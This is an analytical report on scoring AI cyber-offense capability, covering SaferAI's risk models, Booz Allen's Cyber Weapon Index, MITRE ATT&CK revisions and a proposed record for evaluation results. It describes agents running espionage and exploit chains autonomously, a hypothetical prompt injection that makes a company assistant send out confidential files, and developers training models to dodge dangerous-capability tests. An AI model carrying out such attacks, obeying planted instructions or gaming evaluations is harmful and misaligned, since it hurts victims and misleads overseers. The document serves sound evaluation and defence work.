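The model accounts for alternative routes, which a plain product of seven stages ignores. It also allows for some dependence between steps. An attacker who has found a way to move from one computer to the next can often reuse it, so Murray and colleagues ask for one probability covering every use of Lateral Movement in the attack. Multiplying a separate probability for each move would ignore this reuse and underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

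The experts also estimate each tactic's chance of success assuming that the previous tactic has succeeded. Multiplying these estimates gives the right result if success at one tactic implies success at all the earlier ones. That is true in a strict sequence, but Murray and colleagues' order may not match the order of the attack, so considering only the previous tactic can introduce errors.

The probabilities are judgements rather than test results. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts estimated each probability, assuming the attackers had a model that could solve progressively harder tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag exercises, or BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Estimating this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had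 Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the role of five invented experts. On the scenario estimated by both the human experts and the model, the model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower.

The estimated damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of late 2025. It fell in the other two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons for the drop. The simulated experts may have expected AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers, and they may have given narrower ranges than the original estimates, which would lower the averages. The second reason concerns only how the damage was estimated, and Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

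A more lasting result is that the hardest step can change as models improve. SaferAI measures how far each tactic holds an attack back by comparing logarithms:

bottleneck share of a tactic = log p for that tactic / sum of log p over all tactics

Suppose an attack has three tactics with success rates of 90, 60 and 30 per cent. The third accounts for 66 per cent of the difficulty and the second for 28 per cent. If a better model raises the third rate to 80 per cent, the second tactic becomes the main obstacle, accounting for 61 per cent of the difficulty. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, privilege escalation was harder than lateral movement for attackers without AI, but easier for attackers using AI from late 2025. An evaluator who keeps the same weights for years may therefore emphasise a step that is no longer the main obstacle.

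A commenter on SaferAI's post argued that asking experts directly for the total damage they expect would be better than multiplying separate estimates. If an attack becomes very profitable, more people will attempt it, and if losses grow, defenders will spend more to stop it. SaferAI's method leaves out both effects because it treats the number of attackers, their success rate and the damage as independent, and assumes that defences stay the same. SaferAI accepts these limits but replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total wouldn't show which step was responsible. Its post cites older research that supports breaking estimates down, but SaferAI hasn't compared the two approaches for cyberattacks.

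More importantly, no one has checked the models against real incidents. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which examines the danger of another worm like WannaCry, notes that few published models explain how cyber capabilities might lead to harm. Until someone tests such models against actual losses, they are mainly useful for making assumptions clear enough to dispute.

### The Cyber Weapon Index

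Booz Allen, an American government contractor, ranks models by a single number, the Cyber Weapon Index. *The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen, 2026) introduced the index in September with results for 18 models. The company has a commercial interest in the subject, since its press release announced the index together with a product for defending against autonomous attackers.

The index is the average of two scores:

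CWI = (VRS + KCAS) / 2

VRS, the Vulnerability Research Score, measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The two test programs are a small one with a planted flaw and a large library with a real one. KCAS, the Kill Chain Attainment Score, measures how far the model gets in an attack on a live company network. The attack has seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and full administrative control. The model attacks both with and without stolen login details, and Booz Allen repeats each test. Booz Allen checks progress against network traffic and security logs, so a model can't earn points just by claiming success.

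KCAS avoids the worst problem of the seven-stage example because the model has to work through the stages in one continuous attack, so the score reflects how they depend on each other. The final average is harder to defend, as a few of the September results show.

| Model | VRS | KCAS | CWI | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Lateral movement |
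| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 34 | 23 | Lateral movement |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 | 34 | 17 | Credential access |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 34 | 17 | Initial access |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 have the same index, but only Muse Spark took over the network, and Kimi K3 was nearly twice as good at finding flaws. Neither a company worried about intruders on its network nor a software maker worried about undiscovered flaws should treat the two models as equally dangerous.

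KCAS can hide differences too. The three models that scored 34 each reached a different furthest stage: lateral movement, credential access and initial access. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, was puzzled that several models had reached the final objective when the report credited only one with completing the whole attack. He concluded that full marks require reliable success, while a model's furthest stage can reflect an occasional success. If so, the score combines how far a model gets with how often it gets there, and readers need to see the two separately.

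The ranking also depends on the scaffold. Booz Allen gave the models a real attacking machine but no extra software, to compare the models themselves. When it added an attack scaffold to a Claude Sonnet model, the result rivalled that of Claude Mythos, the leader. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that the Sonnet model had ranked 15th. A low position in the index is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

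By late October, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place. The page marks the models that refused to carry out attacks without special permission from their developers. These models can still earn points for finding flaws, but their index scores mix willingness with ability, as 3CB's scores do. Publishing only the VRS for these models would avoid this.

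Sanabria regrets that the index doesn't include costs, since a technically possible attack may be too expensive to interest criminals. He also assumed that nobody was defending the network. Booz Allen describes the network as "defended" and mentions intrusion-detection sensors, but doesn't report that a security team tried to stop the attacks. The index therefore shares this limit with AISI's ranges.

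### Levels that describe what a model can accomplish

AI developers need scores for making decisions more than for ranking models, and several define capability levels that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. Neither level requires a model to perform a set number of ATT&CK techniques.

A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day attacks of every severity against many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

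Because of the word "or", these levels work differently from an average. A model that scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws and zero on moving through networks would average 50 per cent, the same as a model that scored 50 per cent on both. Under OpenAI's definition, the first model could reach High through its one strength. This makes sense for a safety threshold because attackers can use that strength and get the rest of what they need elsewhere.

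The taxonomy still helps evaluators decide whether a model has reached a level. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), written for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, advises companies to list the steps an attacker would have to take and names ATT&CK as a way to map them. Evaluators can then look for steps a model would make easier, but the overall judgement concerns what someone could accomplish with all the steps together.

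Such levels are less precise than a formula. AISI and Irregular already use "hardened" for quite different systems, and a developer that relies on such a word has some freedom to decide when a model has reached a level. SaferAI similarly argues that developers' thresholds in general are open to different interpretations and easy to revise when they become inconvenient. Like Lukošiūtė and Swanda, it also objects to treating capability as a measure of risk.

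*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) instead uses numerical thresholds. It recommends an early warning if a model's safety score falls below 0.6 on Cybench, for help to human attackers, or below 0.5 on PACEbench, for autonomous attacks. Anyone can check whether a model has crossed these thresholds, but their usefulness depends on the quality of the two benchmarks. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose supporting such decisions under uncertainty with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities like those behind SaferAI's scenarios.

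A model that wrote the encryption program from the opening case perfectly every time would not reach High for that alone, because the program doesn't break into anything. If the model could also break in, spread the program to other machines and run it, the evaluator would have to consider these abilities together, even if the model had improved in only one category since the previous test.

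## Attack behaviour without a category, and revisions of the taxonomy

A score built from ATT&CK's categories leaves out any help a model gives with an attack that ATT&CK doesn't list. ATT&CK's techniques are single actions, so it has no entry for how an attacker coordinates them, and MITRE adds a behaviour only after someone has reported it. Agents make both gaps matter more because they can choose their own next steps and may try something nobody has reported.

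### No identifier for coordination

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues complained that ATT&CK had no identifier for the behaviour that set their highest-risk accounts apart. These accounts ran the stages of an attack as one autonomous sequence, choosing the next step in real time and carrying it out without a human. Yet all 13,873 of their observations fitted some existing category.

Both statements can be true, as the espionage campaign with the maximum risk score shows. Its operators connected Claude Code to ordinary penetration-testing tools. The agent scanned the targets' public services, used a flaw in a web server to get into an internal cloud network, and moved further with keys and login tokens it collected there. ATT&CK had a technique for each of these steps but none for an agent deciding what to probe next without waiting for its operator. People still set the strategy, and a person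 directed the final download, but according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the agent needed human input only at a few key moments.

The perfect fit is weaker evidence that the catalogue is complete than it seems, because the labels came from written summaries. Someone searching a summary for techniques will find them, but can easily miss a decision about which technique to use next.

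It is also reasonable to object to their complaint that human attackers have always chained stages together and changed plans on the way, and that ATT&CK never needed an identifier for this because every serious intrusion involves it. The difference now is who makes the decisions, which is a property of the whole operation, so one more technique under a single tactic would describe it badly. Guru and colleagues propose categories that cut across the existing ones, and Anthropic is discussing the matter with MITRE. MITRE's own OCCULT framework already takes a similar approach, recording how someone uses a model separately from the area of attack.

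ATT&CK partly accounts for automation. Its Automated Exfiltration technique separates data theft by a program from data theft by hand, but it covers only one goal, whereas the campaign's agent pursued several in turn.

### New attacks or faster ones

Many security specialists think AI changes the speed and scale of attacks but not the types of attack. MITRE's wording in version 19 mostly fits this view. In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's changelog, the entry on written material covers text that attackers write themselves, pay someone else to write or generate with AI. According to a companion entry, AI tools let attackers produce fake audio and video "at scale". Both entries define the category by the behaviour and treat AI as one way of doing it.

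*MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), from the Russian security company Positive Technologies, summarises MITRE's approach more bluntly, saying that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while the underlying actions stay the same. This is a second-hand account, and MITRE has not followed the principle strictly, since version 19 includes a technique, Query Public AI Services, that attackers can only carry out with AI.

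Security companies say much the same about actual attacks. In Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike says that attackers used AI in 2025 to "accelerate and optimize their existing techniques". ExtraHop's *The Mexican Government Breach Reveals What Attackers Can Do With AI Tools* (2026) attributes the breach's success to known methods that AI made faster and more effective. Both companies sell defences, but that gives them no obvious reason to play down what is new about the attacks.

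The strongest recent example supports both sides. An Odia-language news report on cyberattacks by AI agents (ETV Bharat, 2026) summarises findings that Google's threat analysts published in November. The analysts found a system that compared a web application's code before and after a security update, identified the flaw the update fixed, then wrote and launched an exploit. In at least one case, it went from a new update to an active attack within hours, without human involvement. But the analysts considered the basic methods unchanged, since attackers still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems.

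Writing the exploit falls under Develop Capabilities, and using it on a public website falls under Exploit Public-Facing Application. The labels are the same whether a model does this work in a few hours or a human team takes three weeks. For a company that installs its updates after a week, that difference in time decides whether the attack succeeds.

Some of the evidence for continuity is also partly circular. In a talk listed in the programme of MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, a conference on the catalogue, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues that anyone who tracks ATT&CK techniques over time will find attackers using the same small set for years. He may well be right about most attacks. But if analysts file new conduct under old techniques, a count of techniques will look stable even while attacks change. Guru and colleagues' median stayed at 16 techniques per account during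 a year in which their risk ratings rose.

Technique labels don't show whether a person or an agent chose the steps of an attack. An evaluator can capture this difference by scoring whether a whole attack is completed on a cyber range, provided they also record how long it took and how often a human helped. Beckwith (2026), in *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, similarly advises defenders to look at how techniques combine and in what order.

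### What versions 19 and 20 added

MITRE released version 19 on 28 April 2026, five weeks before Anthropic's complaint. Two of its new techniques concern preparations for an attack:

- Query Public AI Services covers attackers who use a chatbot or similar service to research their targets, for instance to find out who works at a company and which technology it uses.
- Generate Content covers the production of text, audio and video for purposes such as fraud, with or without AI.

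Neither concerns an agent that runs an attack. The release also split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

Version 20 followed on 13 October. MITRE describes the additions to the Enterprise part as "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and also lists the AI-assisted breach in Mexico as a campaign. A campaign entry groups the techniques that attackers used in one operation, but it doesn't create a category for their coordination that an evaluator could assign to a different attack.

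Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide based on version 20, counts nine additions. Seven of them belong to the first eight tactics, from Reconnaissance to Defense Impairment:

- Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection are new techniques under Execution.
- Anti-Automation Evasion is a new technique under Stealth, with two sub-techniques.
- Stage Capabilities and Disable or Modify Tools, which are older techniques, have one new sub-technique each.

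None of these seven covers autonomous chaining. The prompt injection techniques concern attackers who feed instructions to an AI system, and the other additions are for hiding, preparing resources or disabling defences.

MITRE's totals show that the other two additions must be techniques. Between versions 19 and 20, the Enterprise part grew by five techniques and four sub-techniques, and the seven additions above account for three of the techniques and all four sub-techniques. The other two must also belong to the last seven tactics, from Credential Access to Impact. A technique there would normally serve one of those tactics rather than describe an attack from beginning to end, but an entry under Command and Control for malware that receives its commands from a model, for example, would come fairly close to what Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's statement is therefore sound for June 2026, but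 anyone who wants to repeat it for version 20 should check those two techniques first.

The prompt injection techniques create a new ambiguity for evaluators, because a model can be either the attacker that plants hostile instructions for somebody else's AI system or the victim that follows them. The study of malicious instruction files for coding agents tested models as victims, but its results could now go under the same ATT&CK heading as a test of models as attackers. A high score would show that the model can attack others if it was tested as an attacker, but that others can attack its users if it was tested as a victim.

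### How long a new behaviour waits

MITRE says on its page for contributors that it adds only techniques observed in real operations. It rejects suggested behaviours that are hypothetical, have appeared only in a laboratory, or fall under an existing technique. This is stricter than the design document by Strom and colleagues, which allowed published methods that attackers seemed likely to adopt.

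The dates of a few entries give an idea of the delay. The dates for the first three entries come from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's changelogs, including *Campaigns : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*.

| Entry | Earliest report | Added to ATT&CK | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query Public AI Services | February 2024 | April 2026 | 26 months |
| Operation AkaiRyū, a spying campaign against Japan and Central Europe | November 2024 | April 2026 | 17 months |
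| Concealing code in invisible characters | January 2025 | April 2026 | 15 months |
| AI-assisted breach in Mexico | March 2026 or earlier | October 2026 | At least 7 months |

Four entries are too few to establish an average, and two of them are campaigns, which don't need a new category. The delays are also measured from the first report, although the attackers began earlier. Operation AkaiRyū started in June 2024, five months before the first report the changelog cites for it.

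The changelog shows that MITRE's curators retrieved the Microsoft report behind Query Public AI Services in March 2024, within a month of the report's publication. The entry also cites a Google report from February 2026, so they may have been waiting for further cases. In the meantime, an analyst could have used Search Open Websites/Domains, an older technique for looking up targets, but that label would not have shown that the attacker used a chatbot.

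Even if a curator accepted every report immediately, each report would have to wait for the next release. With two releases a year, a report that arrives at a random time waits three months on average.

### Relabelling a result from version 18

Revisions also affect results that evaluators have already published. Defense Evasion is the best example because MITRE's old definition was broad enough to cover both disabling security software and disguising malicious code. Cyber Security 360's *MITRE ATT&CK v19* quotes MITRE's explanation that hiding and breaking through are different behaviours, and that treating them as one had obscured defenders' priorities. With Stealth, the security tools still work but detect nothing unusual, while with Defense Impairment the attacker interferes with the tools.

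Version 19 also retired the technique Impair Defenses (T1562). According to Positive Technologies, MITRE merged it and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), and gave the other sub-techniques new identifiers.

In this invented example, an evaluator runs six programs from one model in a sandbox, labels them under version 18, and later relabels them under version 19.

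| What the program should do | Version 18 (all Defense Evasion) | Version 19 | Worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguise its own instructions | T1027 | T1027, Stealth | Yes |
| Pass itself off as part of Windows | T1036 | T1036, Stealth | No |
| Keep its files out of sight | T1564 | T1564, Stealth | No |
| Switch off an antivirus product | T1562.001 | T1685, Defense Impairment | Yes |
| Block the reports of a security sensor | T1562.006 | T1685, Defense Impairment | Yes |
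| Restart Windows in safe mode, where some security products don't run | T1562.009 | T1688, Defense Impairment | Yes |

To calculate the totals, the evaluator also needs the size of each version. Version 18 had 14 tactics, 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, according to MITRE. Version 19 had 15 tactics, 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, according to its release notes. A category counts as covered if at least one program in it worked.

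| Figure | Version 18 | Version 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that worked | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Success rate by tactic | Defense Evasion 67% | Stealth 33%, Defense Impairment 100% |
| Tactics covered | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | 2 of 15 (13.3%) |
| Techniques covered, with sub-techniques counted under their parent | 2 of 216 (0.9%) | 3 of 222 (1.4%) |
| Techniques and sub-techniques covered, each label counted separately | 4 of 691 (0.6%) | 3 of 697 (0.4%) |

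Only the first row stays the same. Technique coverage rises because restarting in safe mode, formerly a sub-technique, is now a technique. The last figure falls because two successful sub-techniques now share one label. A developer could therefore report that the model had become more dangerous or less dangerous, although nobody had changed it or run it again.

An average over tactics changes too. If the model also succeeded half the time in each of the 13 other tactics, its equally weighted average would be 51.2 per cent under version 18 and 52.2 per cent under version 19. The change is small here because the evaluator tested the two halves of Defense Evasion equally. If the evaluator had used five programs for hiding and one for disabling defences, the single program would count as much as the other five together under version 19.

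The new labels are still an improvement, because they show that this model is good at disabling defences and poor at hiding, which could not be seen from the old figure of 67 per cent. But the evaluator had to go back to the individual programs to find this out. A reader of a report that gives only "Defense Evasion: 67 per cent" cannot tell whether the model did equally well at both.

The change would affect many of the accounts in Anthropic's data. In Guru and colleagues' sample of 832 accounts, 84.4 per cent used Defense Evasion. About 65 per cent used T1027, which now belongs to Stealth, and about 55 per cent used T1562, whose successors belong to Defense Impairment. These shares add up to nearly 120 per cent, but no more than 84.4 per cent of accounts can be in either group, so at least 35 per cent, or roughly 290 accounts, must be in both. Under version 19, each of those accounts would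 have two tactics where it had one before. A reader who compared the number of tactics per account across the two versions might conclude that attackers had broadened their methods.

Earlier revisions changed the totals much more. When MITRE introduced sub-techniques in July 2020, it reduced the number of Enterprise techniques from 266 to 156 and added 272 sub-techniques, according to its *updates july 2020* (2020). A set of twenty techniques that the revision left unchanged would have risen from 7.5 to 12.8 per cent of all techniques.

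Some of the relabelling is mechanical. MITRE published a file that matches old identifiers to new ones. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Published Projects* describes ATT&CK Sync, tools for keeping up with new versions of ATT&CK. The Center developed them because most projects that depend on ATT&CK are tied to one release and soon go out of date.

Other labels need a person's judgement. Hermes Codex's *mitre attack v19 analysis*, an anonymous guide, singles out T1211, which covered exploiting software flaws to evade defences. T1211 now covers only exploitation for stealth, and MITRE created T1687 for exploitation that impairs defences. An evaluator with an old T1211 result has to look at what the exploit did before choosing between the two labels.

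To compare a model tested in 2025 with one tested in 2026, the evaluator should relabel both sets of results under the same version of the taxonomy. The choice of version hardly matters as long as its categories are specific enough for the question, but the newest has the advantage that security teams will recognise its labels.

### Scoring an attack that is new

Relabelling works only once MITRE has created a suitable category. Suppose that in September 2026, under version 19, an agent on a test range hid instructions in a document, and a company's AI assistant read the document and sent the agent confidential files. Version 19 did not yet include either of the prompt injection techniques.

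Phishing deceives a person, and only software read this message, so Phishing would have been a false label even if the document arrived by email. Using that label would have raised the model's coverage by one for something the model had never done, unless it had already succeeded at phishing in another test. Leaving the attack uncounted would have avoided the false label, but the score would not have shown that the agent had stolen the files.

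In this case the tester could have used ATLAS, which already covered prompt injection. If no catalogue lists a method, the tester has no such alternative, and the test can't get the method added because MITRE's rules exclude behaviour seen only in a laboratory. Early warning is meant to find dangerous new methods before criminals use them, but a coverage score can't include such a method until someone uses it against a real victim and someone else reports it.

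The simplest remedy is to count such behaviour separately from the coverage figure. MITRE asks contributors for a short description, the closest existing technique and an explanation of how the new behaviour differs, and a tester could record the same details. Readers could then find the result through the closest technique, and the explanation would keep them from mistaking it for an ordinary success in that category. If MITRE later adds the behaviour, the tester can move the result without rerunning the attack.

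## A common record for evaluation results, worked through on one example

Every result needs a note explaining what happened, whether or not a catalogue lists the attack. Two evaluators can both report 80 per cent for the same ATT&CK technique after testing quite different things. Readers could compare the results only if both evaluators filled in a record with the same fields.

Published guidance covers some of these fields. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on automated tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's industry department (ISED) for the same network, sets out what evaluators should disclose. Neither covers attack taxonomies, so several fields in the table are our own proposals.

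| Field | What to write down | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Object scored | Answer, artefact, run or operation | Proposed here; ISED asks more generally what the evaluator measured |
| Kind of request | Code or knowledge, and whether the request states a harmful purpose | Young and Moody separate code from knowledge; the rest is proposed here |
| Technique label | ATT&CK identifier and version | Proposed here |
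| Evidence level | The result of each check, from reading to a defended system | Proposed here |
| Environment | Platform, permissions, target and defences | Proposed here |
| Model and settings | Version, provider, settings, and whether safeguards were on | The Network and ISED |
| Scaffold and human help | Tools, retries and budget, and what people did for the model | ISED asks for the settings of the whole system; human help is proposed here |
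| Attempts and successes | Both counts, refusals, and how the evaluator combined repeated attempts | The Network; the separate count of refusals is proposed here |
| Agreement among graders | How often graders agreed with each other, and a judge model with people | The Network and Young and Moody |

ISED also wants evaluators to state the purpose of a test and any relationship they have with the model's developer, and both belong at the top of the record.

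Some of these fields can change a score a great deal, even though they look like bookkeeping. Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, as 3CB does, can produce a much higher score than averaging the attempts. The provider matters because companies that serve the same model may compress it or limit the length of its input.

The Network also advises evaluators not to report results on the items they used to improve their prompts. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five items for exploration, then using 70 to 80 per cent of the items for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. This split is hard to apply within each category. MalwareBench, for example, has about eleven original requests in each subcategory, which would leave two or three for the final score.

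Two records can be comparable without matching in every field. The Network wants the same scoring criteria and graders, but accepts different prompts when the aim is to measure each model's best performance. For compliance rates, the requests should be identical because a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer.

Evaluators will sometimes leave a field empty. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a project that collects published test results in one format, treats each absent field as "a claim not made", and the same rule works here. An evaluator who knows that nobody helped the model should write "none", because readers can't infer that from a blank.

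### Evidence beside a category in ATLAS

MITRE already records evidence next to a category in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In September 2025, MITRE added a field called "technique maturity" with three values:

- Feasible means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated means that it has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack by security testers) or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
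- Realized means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

ATLAS's website now lets users filter techniques by this field, which Cunningham and Dotter say helps users prioritize between emerging and mature threats. They also report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so an evaluator who uses its labels has even more reason to record the version.

The field describes a technique rather than a model, so it can't simply be copied into a record of model tests, where the evidence has to be attached to the result. Attackers compressed stolen files long before language models existed, so on ATLAS's scale that technique would count as Realized even if every model failed at it.

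The two scales only partly overlap. Feasible roughly corresponds to success in a sandbox, and Demonstrated to success in a realistic range or against a defended system. ATLAS has no rating for code that somebody has only read, compiled or scanned, and many tests of language models stop there. Realized has no counterpart among the evidence levels, because evaluators don't attack real victims.

### Two records for a program that compresses files

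Archive Collected Data (T1560), a technique under the Collection tactic, covers attackers who compress or encrypt files they have gathered, usually before sending them out of the network. A program that gathers the files in a folder and compresses them is highly dual-use, since backup software does the same.

Suppose two evaluators test the same model on this technique. One asks the model for the program 20 times and has two security specialists read the answers. The other runs the model as an agent on a cyber range, 20 times from the same starting point, and tells it to steal the finance department's documents. Their records might look like this (all figures are invented).

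| Field | Reading test | Range test |
|---|---|---|
| Object scored | Artefact | Part of an operation |
| Kind of request | Code, with no harmful purpose stated | An instruction to gather and compress another person's files |
| Technique label | T1560, ATT&CK version 20, if someone used the program on files taken without permission | T1560, ATT&CK version 20, observed in the range |
| Evidence level | Judged from the text | Worked in a realistic range |
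| Environment | None specified | A Windows computer, an ordinary user's account, no security team |
| Model and settings | Same version and provider, safeguards on | Same version and provider, safeguards off |
| Scaffold and human help | No scaffold, no help | A command line and up to 50 turns, no help |
| Attempts and successes | 20 attempts, 16 successes, no refusals | 20 attempts, 16 successes, no refusals |
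| Agreement among graders | The specialists agreed on 18 of 20 programs (κ = 0.69) | Not needed for the score, because a program compared the archive with the original files |

Both records have the label T1560, a success rate of 80 per cent, and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 58 to 92 per cent.

In the reading test, both specialists accepted 15 programs and rejected 3. They disagreed about the other 2, and a third reader accepted one of those. The result supports the claim that the model readily writes programs of this kind that look right to experts when the request sounds harmless. It doesn't show whether any of the programs work, or how the model would respond to someone who admitted that the files were stolen.

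The evaluator could improve this record with little effort by running all 20 programs in a sandbox on a folder of dummy documents. If 13 of the 16 accepted programs and 1 of the 4 rejected ones worked, the record would gain a second result of 14 out of 20. The original 80 per cent would stay in the record as the result for the lower evidence level.

The range test supports a stronger claim about action. An agent that already has access to a computer can usually find the right documents and compress them without human help, at least when nobody is watching. The test provides less evidence about writing code. Suppose the logs show that the agent wrote a program in 11 of its successful runs and used an archiving tool already on the computer in the other 5. Then only 11 of the 20 runs, or 55 per cent, produced a working program. Even that figure isn't a fair measure of the model's programming,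 because an agent with a suitable tool has no reason to write another. The range test also doesn't show whether the public version of the model would have agreed to the theft, because the safeguards were off.

A developer deciding whether to restrict requests for compression programs would learn from the reading test mainly that the model does not refuse them. A security team would learn more from the range test, because it suggests that an intruder could leave this step to an agent. Neither result indicates much uplift, since anyone can compress a folder in a few clicks on common operating systems. Counting either one as a dangerous capability by itself would be a mistake.

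The two evaluators' confidence intervals also apply only to the single task they repeated 20 times, not to other ways of gathering and compressing files. ISED, by contrast, describes an interval as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with an interval from 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. In *New Report*, which announces a guide to statistics for AI tests, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) likewise warns that common methods of analysis may confuse different notions of performance.

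The purpose of the program in the reading test is also unclear. Defenders have much the same problem when they see a new archive on a server. Cunningham and Dotter's colleagues at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense are working on a confidence score for such ambiguous techniques, based on the context of an action.

### Objections to recording results by category

If the list of categories is fixed, developers know what to prepare for. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting formats may encourage gaming, and public test items can end up in a model's training data. A developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities as much as a high one. To get a low score, it could train its model to refuse only requests that resemble the listed techniques.

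The usual reply is to publish the categories and keep the test items private, as 3CB does with its hardest challenges. ISED recommends withholding a large proportion of the items, because developers can use the published ones to generate more training material.

American institutions have started to work this way, though not yet for malicious code. NIST has launched a programme that tests models on held-out data, which the models have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme will begin with models that handle images and text. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test that Scale AI developed with a NIST centre. This test also uses held-out data.

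Private items alone can't show whether a developer has trained its model to refuse all 20 techniques on a published list, because such a model will also refuse new requests for the same 20. To detect this, the evaluator needs some requests from outside the list. Harmless requests also help, because a model trained crudely to refuse T1560 would probably refuse to back up a user's photographs.

Tests can also become too easy even when no one games them. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that agents built by the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, according to its co-founder David Slater. Slater has a commercial interest in the claim, but the rapid progress on cyber ranges in 2026 makes it plausible. Categories stay useful longer than test items, so an evaluator can keep the label T1560 and replace an easy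 task with one that uses a guarded file server, as long as the record shows the change.

A detailed table could also help criminals choose a model, because it would show which one works best for which technique and with what scaffold. ISED therefore gives different readers different amounts of detail. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can see more, and developers receive the findings they need to fix a weakness.

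The label, evidence level, counts and a general description of the environment in the proposed record could usually be public. The requests, generated code, full logs and any scaffold that greatly improves the results should go only to people who need them. These restrictions are hardly necessary for T1560, but they are for a working exploit for an unpatched flaw. Current practice is looser, at least for requests. Young and Moody found that none of the thirteen collections they reviewed restricts access, vets researchers or has a documented policy for taking material down.

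Outsiders can't check a result if the test items are secret. ISED suggests that evaluators explain how they made and validated a restricted dataset, perhaps giving artificial examples. Readers can then judge the method, but they still have to trust the evaluator about the answers.

Running code for all 706 techniques and sub-techniques would be expensive, and the record doesn't require it. An evaluator can read programs for most techniques, run them for a few and report the evidence level in each case. But cheap tests could crowd out important ones. A team short of money could fill its table with techniques like T1560 (compressing collected data), which can be tested with a dummy folder, and neglect Lateral Movement, which needs several computers and accounts. The Network similarly notes that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. It leaves open which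 work an evaluator with few resources should do first.

The last objection is that a test of outcomes may not need categories. If an agent takes over a company's network, a developer deciding whether to release the model has the result it needs, whichever techniques the agent used. I think this is correct for that decision, and an evaluator could leave the technique field blank. Labels become useful afterwards, when a security team wants to know which actions its monitoring should have caught, or a developer wants to know where the unsuccessful runs stopped. People can add labels later if the evaluator keeps the logs, which is a good reason to follow the Network's advice to keep them in full.

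### What governments and institutes had asked for by late 2026

By late 2026, official guidance covered the reading test better than the range test. The Network's document covers automated grading of answers. It excludes refusal tests, agents and uplift studies, though it refers readers to other guidance for some of these. An evaluator can therefore follow it closely when checking a judge model, but needs other advice for a sandbox or scaffold.

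*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) comes closer to a reporting standard for dangerous capabilities, but it covers chemistry and biology rather than code. It criticises developers who publish results only for models with safeguards on, because those results may understate how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. It also criticises claims that a model scored above the human average when the developer doesn't clearly describe who the humans were. Both criticisms apply equally to tests of malicious code.

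In the United States, much of the public work has come from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide in January 2026, which was open for comment until the end of March and includes a section on analysing and reporting results. ISED also points evaluators to a report template from the centre. In August, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presented another draft, to help organisations build assessments around their own objectives. That flexibility suits a company buying software, but it won't by itself make two companies' results comparable.

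The Frontier Model Forum recommends ATT&CK for mapping attacks. NIST's slides for a workshop in May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), also included an item on the Forum's information sharing. NIST uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Such an exchange could include test results, but it is not a common format for them.

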